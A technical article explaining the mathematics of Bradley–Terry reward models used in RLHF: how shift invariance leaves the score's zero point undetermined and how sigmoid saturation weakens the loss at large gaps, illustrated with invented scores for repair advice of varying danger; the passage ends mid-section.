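# Shift invariance and sigmoid saturation in Bradley–Terry reward models

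## How a reward model is trained from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request to a language model and a possible answer, and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model toward the answers people prefer. To produce the training data, annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns those marks into scores. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so it sets no score at which an answer becomes unacceptable. It also gives nearly the same result for a large difference as for a very large one. Both properties matter most for answers that are rare and dangerous.

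### Prompts, responses and preference pairs

A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response is the text the model produces. In the example used throughout, a user asks how to repair something at home, and the model produces four responses. Response A is correct, clear and complete. Response B is correct but curt. Response C would fix the fault but might cause minor damage, such as a scratched surface. Response D contains an instruction that could kill the person who follows it.

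A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each prompt could yield 6 to 36 pairs, many of which shared a response. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model overfit when these pairs were shuffled into the dataset as if they were independent, so OpenAI grouped all pairs from the same prompt together instead.

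Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual reason for asking raters for comparisons instead of marks out of ten. A rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. But the label is relative, and as Lambert points out, the preferred response need not be correct. It only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. An annotator who sees C next to D will pick C, and that label has the same form as the label for A over B.

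The quality of the comparison data also depends on which responses the developers pair up. Zhao notes that if every losing response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse distinctions, such as when to refuse, but not subtle ones about truthfulness. If the two responses are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

### From a language model to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model, which turns the text it has processed so far into a long vector of numbers and uses that vector to compute probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). They add a small linear layer, called a head, that maps the vector at the last token to a single score, written r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y.

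During training, the network scores the two responses in a pair separately, each together with the prompt. The training algorithm then changes the network's weights to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Lambert reports that developers most commonly go through the data only once, because further passes lead to overfitting. After training, the reward model can score any single response, including one that no annotator has seen.

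### The Bradley–Terry probability and loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of the two strengths:

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Reward models use scores that can be any number, positive or negative, so developers write each strength as an exponential, p = eʳ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential leaves

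P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones. For a labelled pair, its input is the reward gap Δ, which is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other response to the same prompt.

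If an event has probability P, its odds are P / (1 − P), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the reward gap, which is the difference between the two scores. VSNi, which makes the statistics package Genstat, derives this identity in its manual. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means about 7.4 to 1.

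To fit the scores, developers look for the network weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one pair is

L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^−Δ)

and for the whole dataset is the average over pairs. Statisticians will recognise a logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose a reward model gives the four household-repair responses scores of 6 for A, 5 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D (invented numbers). For the pair in which the annotator preferred A to B, the gap is 6 − 5 = 1, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is σ(1) ≈ 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 ≈ 0.313. If the annotator had preferred B, the gap would have been −1, the probability 0.269 and the loss 1.313. A model that gave both responses the same score would have a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whichever response the annotator preferred. The probability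 and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 106 and 105 would give the same results.

### From taste tests to language models

Bradley and Terry presented their model in a *Biometrika* paper on the method of paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. In *Paired Comparisons*, a later overview of the field, Bradley named food technology, marketing research and sports competitions as the most notable applications. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews a number of ways to derive the model and adds a new one, a proof that under plausible constraints it is the simplest model of pairwise comparison by an explicit measure of simplicity.

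In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained reinforcement learning systems on human comparisons. Other researchers applied the approach to text summarisation in 2020. OpenAI then used Bradley–Terry reward models for InstructGPT, and Meta used them for Llama 2 in 2023.

Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than sport does. In a league, each team plays many matches, and the analyst only wants one score per team. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley–Terry formula in AI. A public chatbot arena ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, the items are individual responses, and each is typically compared only once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires on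 the order of N log N of them, far more than the data contain.

The method still works because the network computes each score from features of the text instead of estimating it separately, so similar responses share evidence. A. Springall used a similar idea in 1973, making the logarithm of each item's strength a linear function of measured variables, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Bradley Terry model*. A reward model replaces the linear function with a neural network. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with enough data, a simple network fitted in this way predicts preference probabilities accurately. Their guarantee for the scores themselves holds only up to an additive constant.

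### Two uses of the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. Given the four household-repair responses, it would return A. Lambert notes that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Best-of-N selection does not change the language model. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers also train the language model on the selected responses.

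Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order, such as doubling every score, leaves the winner unchanged. Sun and colleagues build on this to argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and that the Bradley–Terry loss is one of several ways to achieve that.

In reinforcement learning the size of the gaps matters too. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to itself, this process finds responses that score well because the reward model is mistaken about them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model. For each response the language model receives

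r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model in training gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a positive number that sets the price of drift. Averaged over the language model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

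The optimum of the penalised objective has a closed form, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier. The best language model multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two responses to the same prompt the rescaling cancels:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [ π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the reference model writes B twice as often as A. With the gap of 1 from above and β = 0.5, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, so the trained model writes A about 3.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the trained model writes A about 11,000 times as often as B. In general, the reward gap divided by β is the change in the log-odds between two responses. Real training only approximates this optimum, since nobody can enumerate every possible response. If the gap between a harmless response and a lethal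 one is too small, the trained language model will produce the lethal one too often.

### Choice certainty, strength and severity

The size of the score gap a reward model learns depends on what the labels measure. The Bradley–Terry model treats a label as the outcome of a noisy choice. In Sun and colleagues' account, every response has a true score, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the annotator picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the probability of choosing one response is the sigmoid of its true score minus the other's. A normal distribution gives the Thurstone model instead. The noise could equally come from one person who would choose differently on another day.

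On either reading, a large gap means high choice certainty, which is how consistently annotators pick the same response of a pair. Most pairs receive a single label, so the reward model has to infer this certainty from many similar pairs.

Some annotation forms ask for a strength rating, which records how much better the preferred response is on a scale with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that has no tie option. A single annotator can give a strength rating to a single pair without making repeated choices. In most projects, developers discard the rating before training and keep only which response was preferred.

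Severity is how bad the consequences of a response would be for the user. Neither the annotators' certainty nor their rating determines it. Nearly all annotators might prefer A to B, and rate it "significantly better" for its friendlier tone, even though B would harm nobody. In the invented scores, B beats C by 2 points and C beats D by 2 points. Both gaps correspond to annotators agreeing about 88 times in 100, and both pairs have a loss of 0.127. But following C would scratch a surface, while following D may kill someone.

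Zhao describes a milder case from medicine, in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records the preference but not how much weight the rater gave to caution and how much to brevity, so the reward model has to infer this from other comparisons. The inference can be badly wrong when annotators overlook a danger. Suppose D is fluent and confident, and its fatal instruction looks routine. Half the annotators might then prefer it to C, which would drive the reward gap between the two to zero even though D would be just as lethal.

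## Mathematical analysis: why comparisons leave the zero point undetermined

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Because of this shift invariance, preference pairs cannot determine a zero point, which is a reward with a fixed meaning, such as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

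### The invariance proof

Let r be any reward model and let C be any function of the prompt alone. Define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For a preferred response y⁺ and the other response y⁻, the second model's gap is

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + C(x) − r(x, y⁻) − C(x) = Δ

Both models therefore give the same probability σ(Δ) and the same loss −log σ(Δ) on every pair, and so the same average loss on any dataset. Lambert states the special case in which C is a single constant. In general, C can differ for each prompt, so a dataset with 100,000 prompts leaves 100,000 values of C undetermined. More comparisons between responses to the same prompts would not determine these values, because the equality holds for every possible pair.

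Rankings also leave the zero point undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves shift invariance for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses. In this model, the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the remainder, and so on, each time with probability proportional to eʳ. Adding C(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator of every choice probability by e^C(x), so the factor cancels.

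Suppose a user asks two repair questions. For the first, the language model writes four harmless responses that differ only in clarity. For the second, it writes four responses that could each kill the user, some more likely than others. Annotators compare the responses within each question and rank each set from first to fourth. The table shows invented scores from three reward models, which all assign the same four scores to the harmless responses.

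| Rank within its set | Harmless set, all models | Lethal set, model 1 | Lethal set, model 2 | Lethal set, model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | −5 | 15 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | −7 | 13 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | −9 | 11 |

The six pairs have gaps of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in every column, so every model has the same average training loss, 0.107. Yet model 2 scores every lethal response below every harmless one, and model 3 does the reverse.

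### What comparisons identify

The data can still determine the gaps, since under the logistic assumption each gap equals the log-odds of the annotators' choice. The unit of the gap comes from the annotators' noise. Sun and colleagues describe a version of the model in which the noise has a scale b and the choice probability is σ((r_A − r_B)/b). Doubling both the true scores and b leaves this probability unchanged, so developers set b to 1 and measure gaps in multiples of the noise. Careful annotators thus produce larger gaps than careless ones for the same responses. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If 88 of 100 annotators prefer the same response, the gap is 2.0 under logistic noise and about 1.2 under the standard normal noise of the Thurstone model.

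Comparisons determine the unit of reward only if the labels are noisy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse how much unlimited data could reveal about a reward function. If annotators err more often when two options are closer in reward, the frequency of their errors reveals the size of the difference, whereas error-free labels reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on having many labels for each pair, but reward-model datasets usually have one.

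The score gap between two responses that nobody compared directly has to come from a chain of comparisons. The responses form a graph in which a line joins any two that annotators compared. If they compared A with B and B with C, the two gaps add up to the gap between A and C. If they compared only A with B and C with D, the pairs are not connected, and a developer who estimates each score separately can shift C and D together without changing the loss. Each connected group of responses therefore has its own free constant. Ranking all the responses to a prompt connects them, but comparisons within prompts never connect responses to different prompts.

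Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) rank student work from teachers' comparisons. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, they note that estimates can become unstable when the comparison graph is sparse or poorly connected. A Bayesian prior stabilises the estimates by pulling the scores toward values chosen in advance. If every item's prior is centred at zero, it also fixes the overall level of the scores, but zero then marks an average item, however good or bad the average is.

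Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. The gap would then include C(x₁) − C(x₂), so the label would constrain the difference between the two shifts. Enough such labels would leave one free constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt. Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons because responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so annotators label more of the pairs correctly. In their Gaussian example, quadrupling the variance of the scores raises the share of correct labels from about 67.5% to 77.8%. Their analysis assumes that an annotator can judge both kinds of pair on one scale, which may be hard if one response is a repair guide and the other a poem.

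Even then, the last constant would remain undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that it could be removed by letting an annotator compare a piece of behaviour with an empty one, whose total reward is zero by definition. Unlimited data of this kind determine the reward of everything that can happen in their setting. The outside-option model, covered in a later section, gives language-model training a similar reference point.

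### Convergence up to an additive constant

Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns gaps that a neural network learns from text features. It makes four main assumptions:

- A known embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and the true reward depends only on those numbers.
- The true preference probabilities vary smoothly with the embedding and satisfy further regularity conditions.
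- The annotators' choices follow the logistic model.
- Training brings the network close to the lowest loss it can reach.

Under these assumptions the error in the predicted preference probabilities tends to zero as the number of comparisons n grows. In a large part of the embedding space, the error in the gaps does too:

| [r(1) − r(2)] − [r̂(1) − r̂(2)] | → 0

Here r is the true reward and r̂ is the learned one. Sun and colleagues summarise this as convergence to the real reward "up to an additive constant". The theorem bounds an average error over pairs like those in the training data. If each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the bound allows a different constant for each prompt.

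The guaranteed error bound also falls very slowly when embeddings are large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the probability error falls as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the amount of data, d is the embedding dimension, and s grows with the smoothness of the true preferences. For s = 2 and d = 4,096, ten times as much data lowers the bound by about 0.1%. Real reward models may learn much faster, since their task may depend on far fewer than 4,096 dimensions, but the theorem does not establish that.

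If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, even the gaps between scores depend on how often each pair occurs in the data. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and A over C 90% of the time each. The first two frequencies imply gaps of 2.2 and hence a gap of 4.4 between A and C, at which the model predicts that annotators choose A over C 98.8% of the time. No scores fit all three frequencies, so the fitted gap between A and C falls between 2.2 and 4.4, depending on the mix of pairs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when no Bradley–Terry model matches the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution from which developers sampled the responses.

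### Prompt-only features in a linear scoring head

A reward model's scoring head is linear, and its gradient shows how information about the prompt drops out of training. Divide the features that enter the head into φ(x), which depend only on the prompt, and ψ(x, y), which depend on the response as well:

r(x, y) = u·φ(x) + v·ψ(x, y) + b

Here u and v are lists of weights and b is a constant. A feature in φ might record that the question concerns mains electricity, and one in ψ that the response tells the user to switch off the power. In the gap between two responses, the prompt features and the constant cancel:

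Δ = v·[ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)]

The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ), so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂v = −σ(−Δ) [ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)]

∂L/∂u = −σ(−Δ) [φ(x) − φ(x)] = 0

∂L/∂b = −σ(−Δ) [1 − 1] = 0

The loss therefore never changes u or b. They keep their starting values, unless the developer adds weight decay, which shrinks them toward zero.

The same cancellation affects any response feature that has equal values on both sides of a pair. Suppose one feature in ψ equals 1 if a response contains a lethal instruction and 0 otherwise. This feature is 1 for all four responses in the table's lethal set and 0 for all four in the harmless set, so its weight receives no gradient from any of the twelve pairs. Only mixed pairs, such as C against D in the original example, contribute a gradient to this weight.

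### Why shared weights may give a common level

Mixed pairs can give the scores a usable common level across prompts. Suppose training on thousands of mixed pairs from other prompts has given the lethality feature a weight of −10. The head applies this weight to every response, including the four lethal ones that annotators compared only with each other. All four scores fall by 10, which turns model 1 in the table into model 2. The invariance proof allows an arbitrary shift for each prompt, but a network that uses the same weights for every prompt cannot produce every such shift. If its scores depend mostly on response features, and those features mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, scores for different prompts will be roughly comparable.

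The loss does not enforce this. In a real network the vector at the last token mixes information about the prompt and the response, and an update that widens a gap usually moves the level as well. Take a linear head on fixed vectors, h⁺ for the preferred response and h⁻ for the other. A gradient step of size η adds ησ(−Δ)(h⁺ − h⁻) to the weights, so the sum of the pair's scores changes by

ησ(−Δ)(h⁺ + h⁻)·(h⁺ − h⁻) = ησ(−Δ)(‖h⁺‖² − ‖h⁻‖²)

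The pair's level rises if the preferred response has the longer vector and falls if it has the shorter one. Vector length need not be related to quality, and the loss on the pair would be the same at any level.

Testing on held-out pairs does not reveal such drift, because ranking accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher) also depends only on gaps. Two reward models with similar accuracy can also disagree within a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. On the two tasks with preference pairs, accuracy among models of the same size had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. A shift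 cannot explain this, since each choice took place within one prompt, so the training data had also left some of the gaps uncertain.

### Uses in which the shift cancels

Skalse and colleagues show that information missing from a data source doesn't matter for a given use if all reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result. For shift invariance, the test is to add a different number to each prompt's scores and check whether the result changes. They also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous, so further processing of the preference probabilities cannot recover the missing zero point.

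Best-of-N selection passes the test, since all its candidates answer the same prompt and a shift preserves their order.

Reinforcement learning passes it on average. In a policy-gradient method, the language model writes a response and the algorithm moves the weights in the direction that makes this response more probable, by an amount proportional to its score. A shift adds C(x) times the average of ∇ log π(y|x), where ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to the weights. That average is zero because probabilities sum to one:

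Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Adding a constant to both scores changes the individual updates but not their average. Suppose the language model writes A and B with equal probability, and a single weight equal to the log-odds of A controls the choice. With scores of 6 and 5, the update is 3 after A and −2.5 after B, which averages 0.25. With scores of 106 and 105, the updates are 53 and −52.5, which also average 0.25 but vary far more. Algorithms reduce this variation by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical score for the prompt. If the baseline is the average of the two scores, every update is 0.25 regardless of the constant. Rafailov and colleagues warn that training can become unstable without such a correction. Developers can train a second network to estimate the baseline, though this can be difficult. Earlier projects instead used the score of a human-written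 response.

The shift also leaves the optimum of the drift-penalised objective unchanged. Adding C(x) to every score multiplies every response's weight e^(r/β) by the same factor, e^(C(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Rafailov and colleagues use this result in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same best language model. Each set of equivalent functions contains exactly one of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and DPO learns that one.

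In DPO, a response scores zero when the trained model is as likely to write it as the reference model is, whether or not the response is acceptable. Suppose the reference model writes only the four responses in one of the table's sets, with equal probability, and β = 1. Scores of 6, 5, 3 and 1 then become about 1.03, 0.03, −1.97 and −3.97. The lethal set gets these same scores under all three reward models, so two lethal responses score above zero.

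### Uses in which the shift matters

A score threshold fails the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) includes reward models in a class of fast models for bounded decisions, such as whether a response is safe to display. A developer might make that decision by releasing every response with a score above zero. In the table, this rule blocks all four lethal responses under model 2 and releases all four under models 1 and 3. Setting a threshold requires evidence about where acceptable responses fall on the score scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss on same-prompt pairs does not provide. Meta used a threshold on reward-model scores for Llama 2, as a later section describes.

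Comparisons across prompts have the same problem. A developer may rank prompts by their average score to find a language model's weak subjects, or keep the highest-scoring tenth of all responses as training data. If the shift for electrical questions happens to be high, electrical answers will look strong and fill the selected tenth.

Switching between reward models can change the shift for every prompt at once. A threshold tuned on the old model may release or block far more responses with the new one, even if the gaps between scores are the same in both models. Developers who run several reward models side by side face this problem on every prompt. A cautious team might give each response the lowest score that any of its models assigns. Suppose one model fails to detect the danger in D and scores C at 3 and D at 4, while another detects it and scores C at 3 and D at −5. The lowest scores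 are 3 for C and −5 for D, so the system picks C. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores leaves its loss unchanged, but the lowest scores become 3 for C and 4 for D, so the system picks D, the lethal response. Averaging the two models' scores would have selected C both times, because the shift raises both responses' averages equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues note that taking the minimum or median across reward models is meaningless when the models have different shifts. To fix the level, they add a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls the midpoint of each training pair toward zero. This makes scores comparable across models, but it also pulls the midpoint toward zero whether both responses are harmless or both are lethal. Models do not need this correction if they are trained on labels that describe each response by itself, such as toxicity ratings.

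A shift also matters when a system should decline to answer because every candidate is bad. Best-of-N selection always returns one of its candidates, so for the lethal set it returns the least dangerous of the four. A threshold would let the system return nothing, but only if the scores have a meaningful level. The developer can instead add a refusal to the candidates. A refusal is a response to the same prompt, so the shift cancels, and the system declines whenever the refusal scores highest. This works only if the reward model has learned the gap between refusals and bad answers, which requires training pairs that compare the two.

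## Mathematical analysis: why the loss barely distinguishes large gaps

Comparisons constrain the gaps between scores but not their overall level. The constraint weakens as a gap grows, because the sigmoid flattens and further widening hardly changes the loss or its gradient. This saturation makes it hard to train the model to put a much larger gap between a good response and a lethal one than between a good response and a clumsy one.

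### The gradient at different gaps

The loss for one pair is L = log(1 + e^−Δ), and its derivative with respect to the gap is

dL/dΔ = −e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ) = −1 / (1 + e^Δ) = −σ(−Δ)

The gradient is negative, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Its size, σ(−Δ), is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred.

| Gap Δ | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
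|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

At large gaps the loss and the gradient are both close to e^−Δ, so each extra point of gap divides both by about 2.7. The loss falls by 0.380 when the gap widens from 0 to 1, by 0.0067 when it widens from 5 to 10, and by 0.000045 when it widens from 10 to 1,000.

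The loss saturates only for correctly ordered pairs. When a pair is wrongly ordered with a gap of −10, the loss is about 10 and the gradient's magnitude is almost 1, so a confident mistake produces a strong correction.

In a network, the chain rule multiplies σ(−Δ) by the derivative of the gap with respect to each weight. If those derivatives are of similar size, one pair with a gap of 0 contributes as much to an update as about 11,000 pairs with a gap of 10. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the total update but do not change the relative contributions of the pairs in a batch.

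### Certainty mistaken for severity

Suppose many annotators compare A with D, and a share q of them prefer A. The average loss on these labels is −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ), and its derivative is

σ(Δ) − q

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, when the model's probability for a response equals q, the share of annotators who chose it. The fitted gap is then log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds of that choice.

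If 99% of annotators prefer A to C and 99% prefer A to D, both gaps are log 99, or about 4.6. C and D get the same score, although only D is lethal. A copy of A with a spelling mistake in every sentence would also get that score if 99% of annotators preferred the original. The gap measures how certain the choice is, and a developer who reads it as severity would conclude that all three flaws are equally bad.

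Adding direct comparisons between C and D lowers D's score. Suppose 99% of annotators choose C over D, and the dataset contains equal numbers of all three comparisons. No scores fit all three shares exactly, because gaps of 4.6 between A and C and between C and D would put D 9.2 points below A, not 4.6. The best fit places C 3.9 points below A and D 7.8 points below A. D's score falls by 3.2 points even though annotators' choices between A and D haven't changed. The new labels show only that annotators agree D is worse than C, and would be the same if D were harmless but full of spelling mistakes.

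Certainty also depends on how easily annotators can see a difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the product of the true difference in value and the annotator's attention. Labels can identify only this sum, so log-odds near zero can come from two equally good responses or from a large difference that few annotators notice. More labels of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases.

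Xing illustrates this with data from a perception experiment in which the true differences were known. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per step of difference for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, so a three-step difference corresponds to a log-odds gap of about 1.4 for the former and 8.1 for the latter. A single answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since participants answered faster when it was large. Judging angles is much simpler than judging repair advice, but one choice revealed little about magnitude even in this experiment, where the magnitude was objective.

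### Unanimous votes

If every annotator prefers A to D, then q = 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite optimum exists. This is normal in reward-model data, because most pairs have only one label, so their labels are automatically unanimous. A network that orders every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by doubling all its scores.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study datasets in which an error-free judge picks the best of N responses and the developer pairs it with another of the N. They prove that the best fit is unbounded if the class of reward models sets no limit on the scores, and that otherwise the fitted gaps depend on the limit.

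In practice, the length of training also sets the gap. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on a single gap that starts at zero, and let t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For small steps, the gap then satisfies

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + t

The gap Δ reaches 5 at t ≈ 152, 10 at t ≈ 22,000 and 20 at t ≈ 485 million. In a real network each update moves many gaps at once, so the times differ, but the gradient shrinks by the same factor σ(−Δ). Most developers train for only one pass through the data, which stops the gaps' growth early.

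Regularisation, a penalty on large weights or scores, can stop it too. For the same unanimous votes on a pair, adding (λ/2)Δ² to the loss gives an optimal gap of 3.4 for λ = 0.01, 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tuned their penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) introduces a different penalty, which guarantees a finite optimum and slows the growth of the gap as the predicted probability approaches 1. Both methods limit overconfidence, but neither uses information about severity.

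How developers build pairs can also determine the gap. Pukdee and colleagues analyse a variant in which the developer pairs the best of N responses with one drawn independently from the language model. The best of N is labelled the winner even when the independent response is better, so the data contain some reversals and the gaps are finite. If the language model writes A, B, C and D equally often, their formula gives a gap between C and D of log 3 ≈ 1.1 for N = 2 and log 15 ≈ 2.7 for N = 4. The formula uses only the ranking of the responses and how often the language model writes each one, so making D more lethal would not change the gap.

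### How many comparisons a large gap requires

Repeated comparisons with occasional disagreement give a finite gap, but a large gap takes a great many of them. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. One comparison carries P(1 − P) of information about the gap, where P is the probability of the more likely choice. After n independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nP(1 − P)). A standard error of 1 therefore requires

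n = 1 / (P(1 − P)) = e^Δ + 2 + e^−Δ

This comes to 4 comparisons for a gap of 0, about 10 for a gap of 2, 150 for a gap of 5 and 22,000 for a gap of 10. The last figure is too low, because annotators are expected to choose the worse response only once in 22,000 comparisons at that gap. There is about a 37% chance that they never choose it, which makes the estimate infinite.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. The paper tests eight ways of choosing pairs for annotation, and selection by Fisher information works best. This criterion favours pairs whose responses differ in many features but whose outcome is uncertain. A developer who follows it will collect few labels for A against D.

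Estimating a large gap through a chain of smaller ones takes far fewer comparisons. If four intermediate responses divide a gap of 10 into five links of 2, and each link gets m comparisons, each link's estimate has a variance of 9.5/m and the five variances add up to 47.6/m. Setting this sum to 1 gives about 48 comparisons per link, or about 240 in total. Four links of 2.5 would take about 230, and ten links of 1 would take about 510, because the errors of many links accumulate.

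### When a chain exists

A chain from A to D requires responses of intermediate quality, and annotators must compare each response with the next. Responses in reward-model data rarely form such a chain because each typically appears in only one pair. The network can still connect pairs through shared features. It might learn from one prompt that a vague warning is worse than a clear one, and from another that no warning is worse than a vague one.

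Some methods of building pairs remove the intermediate comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that if developers use the best of N responses as the winner and the worst of N as the loser, the comparisons concentrate on the single best and single worst responses as N grows. Discarding pairs of two bad responses removes comparisons that link responses near the bottom of the scale.

Pukdee and colleagues varied how often responses of different quality appeared in comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with harmlessness labels. Including more low-scoring responses improved ranking accuracy, and including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. They attribute this to the mediocre responses between harmful and acceptable ones. They measured whether the model ordered pairs correctly, so the experiment does not show that the gaps became more accurate.

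Xing proves that a single scale of scores can reproduce all the log-odds exactly if and only if they sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. This condition can fail when annotators notice a flaw more easily in some comparisons than in others. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's flaw is more obvious next to B. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, even though the majority judges every pair correctly.

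Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, violate the condition only slightly. In Xing's analysis of 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, inconsistent loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The largest log-odds were about 1.8, close to the links of 2 in the example. But these votes average over many prompts and compare whole models, so they are weak evidence about a single lethal response.

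Even an accurate chain does not measure severity, because five steps of increasingly sloppy spelling could add up to the same gap of 10 as five steps of increasing danger.

### How annotator errors cap the gap

Annotators sometimes click the wrong button or stop paying attention, whatever the two responses are. Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on comparisons of short video clips. They assumed that annotators answered at random 10% of the time, because the error rate does not fall to zero even when two clips differ extremely.

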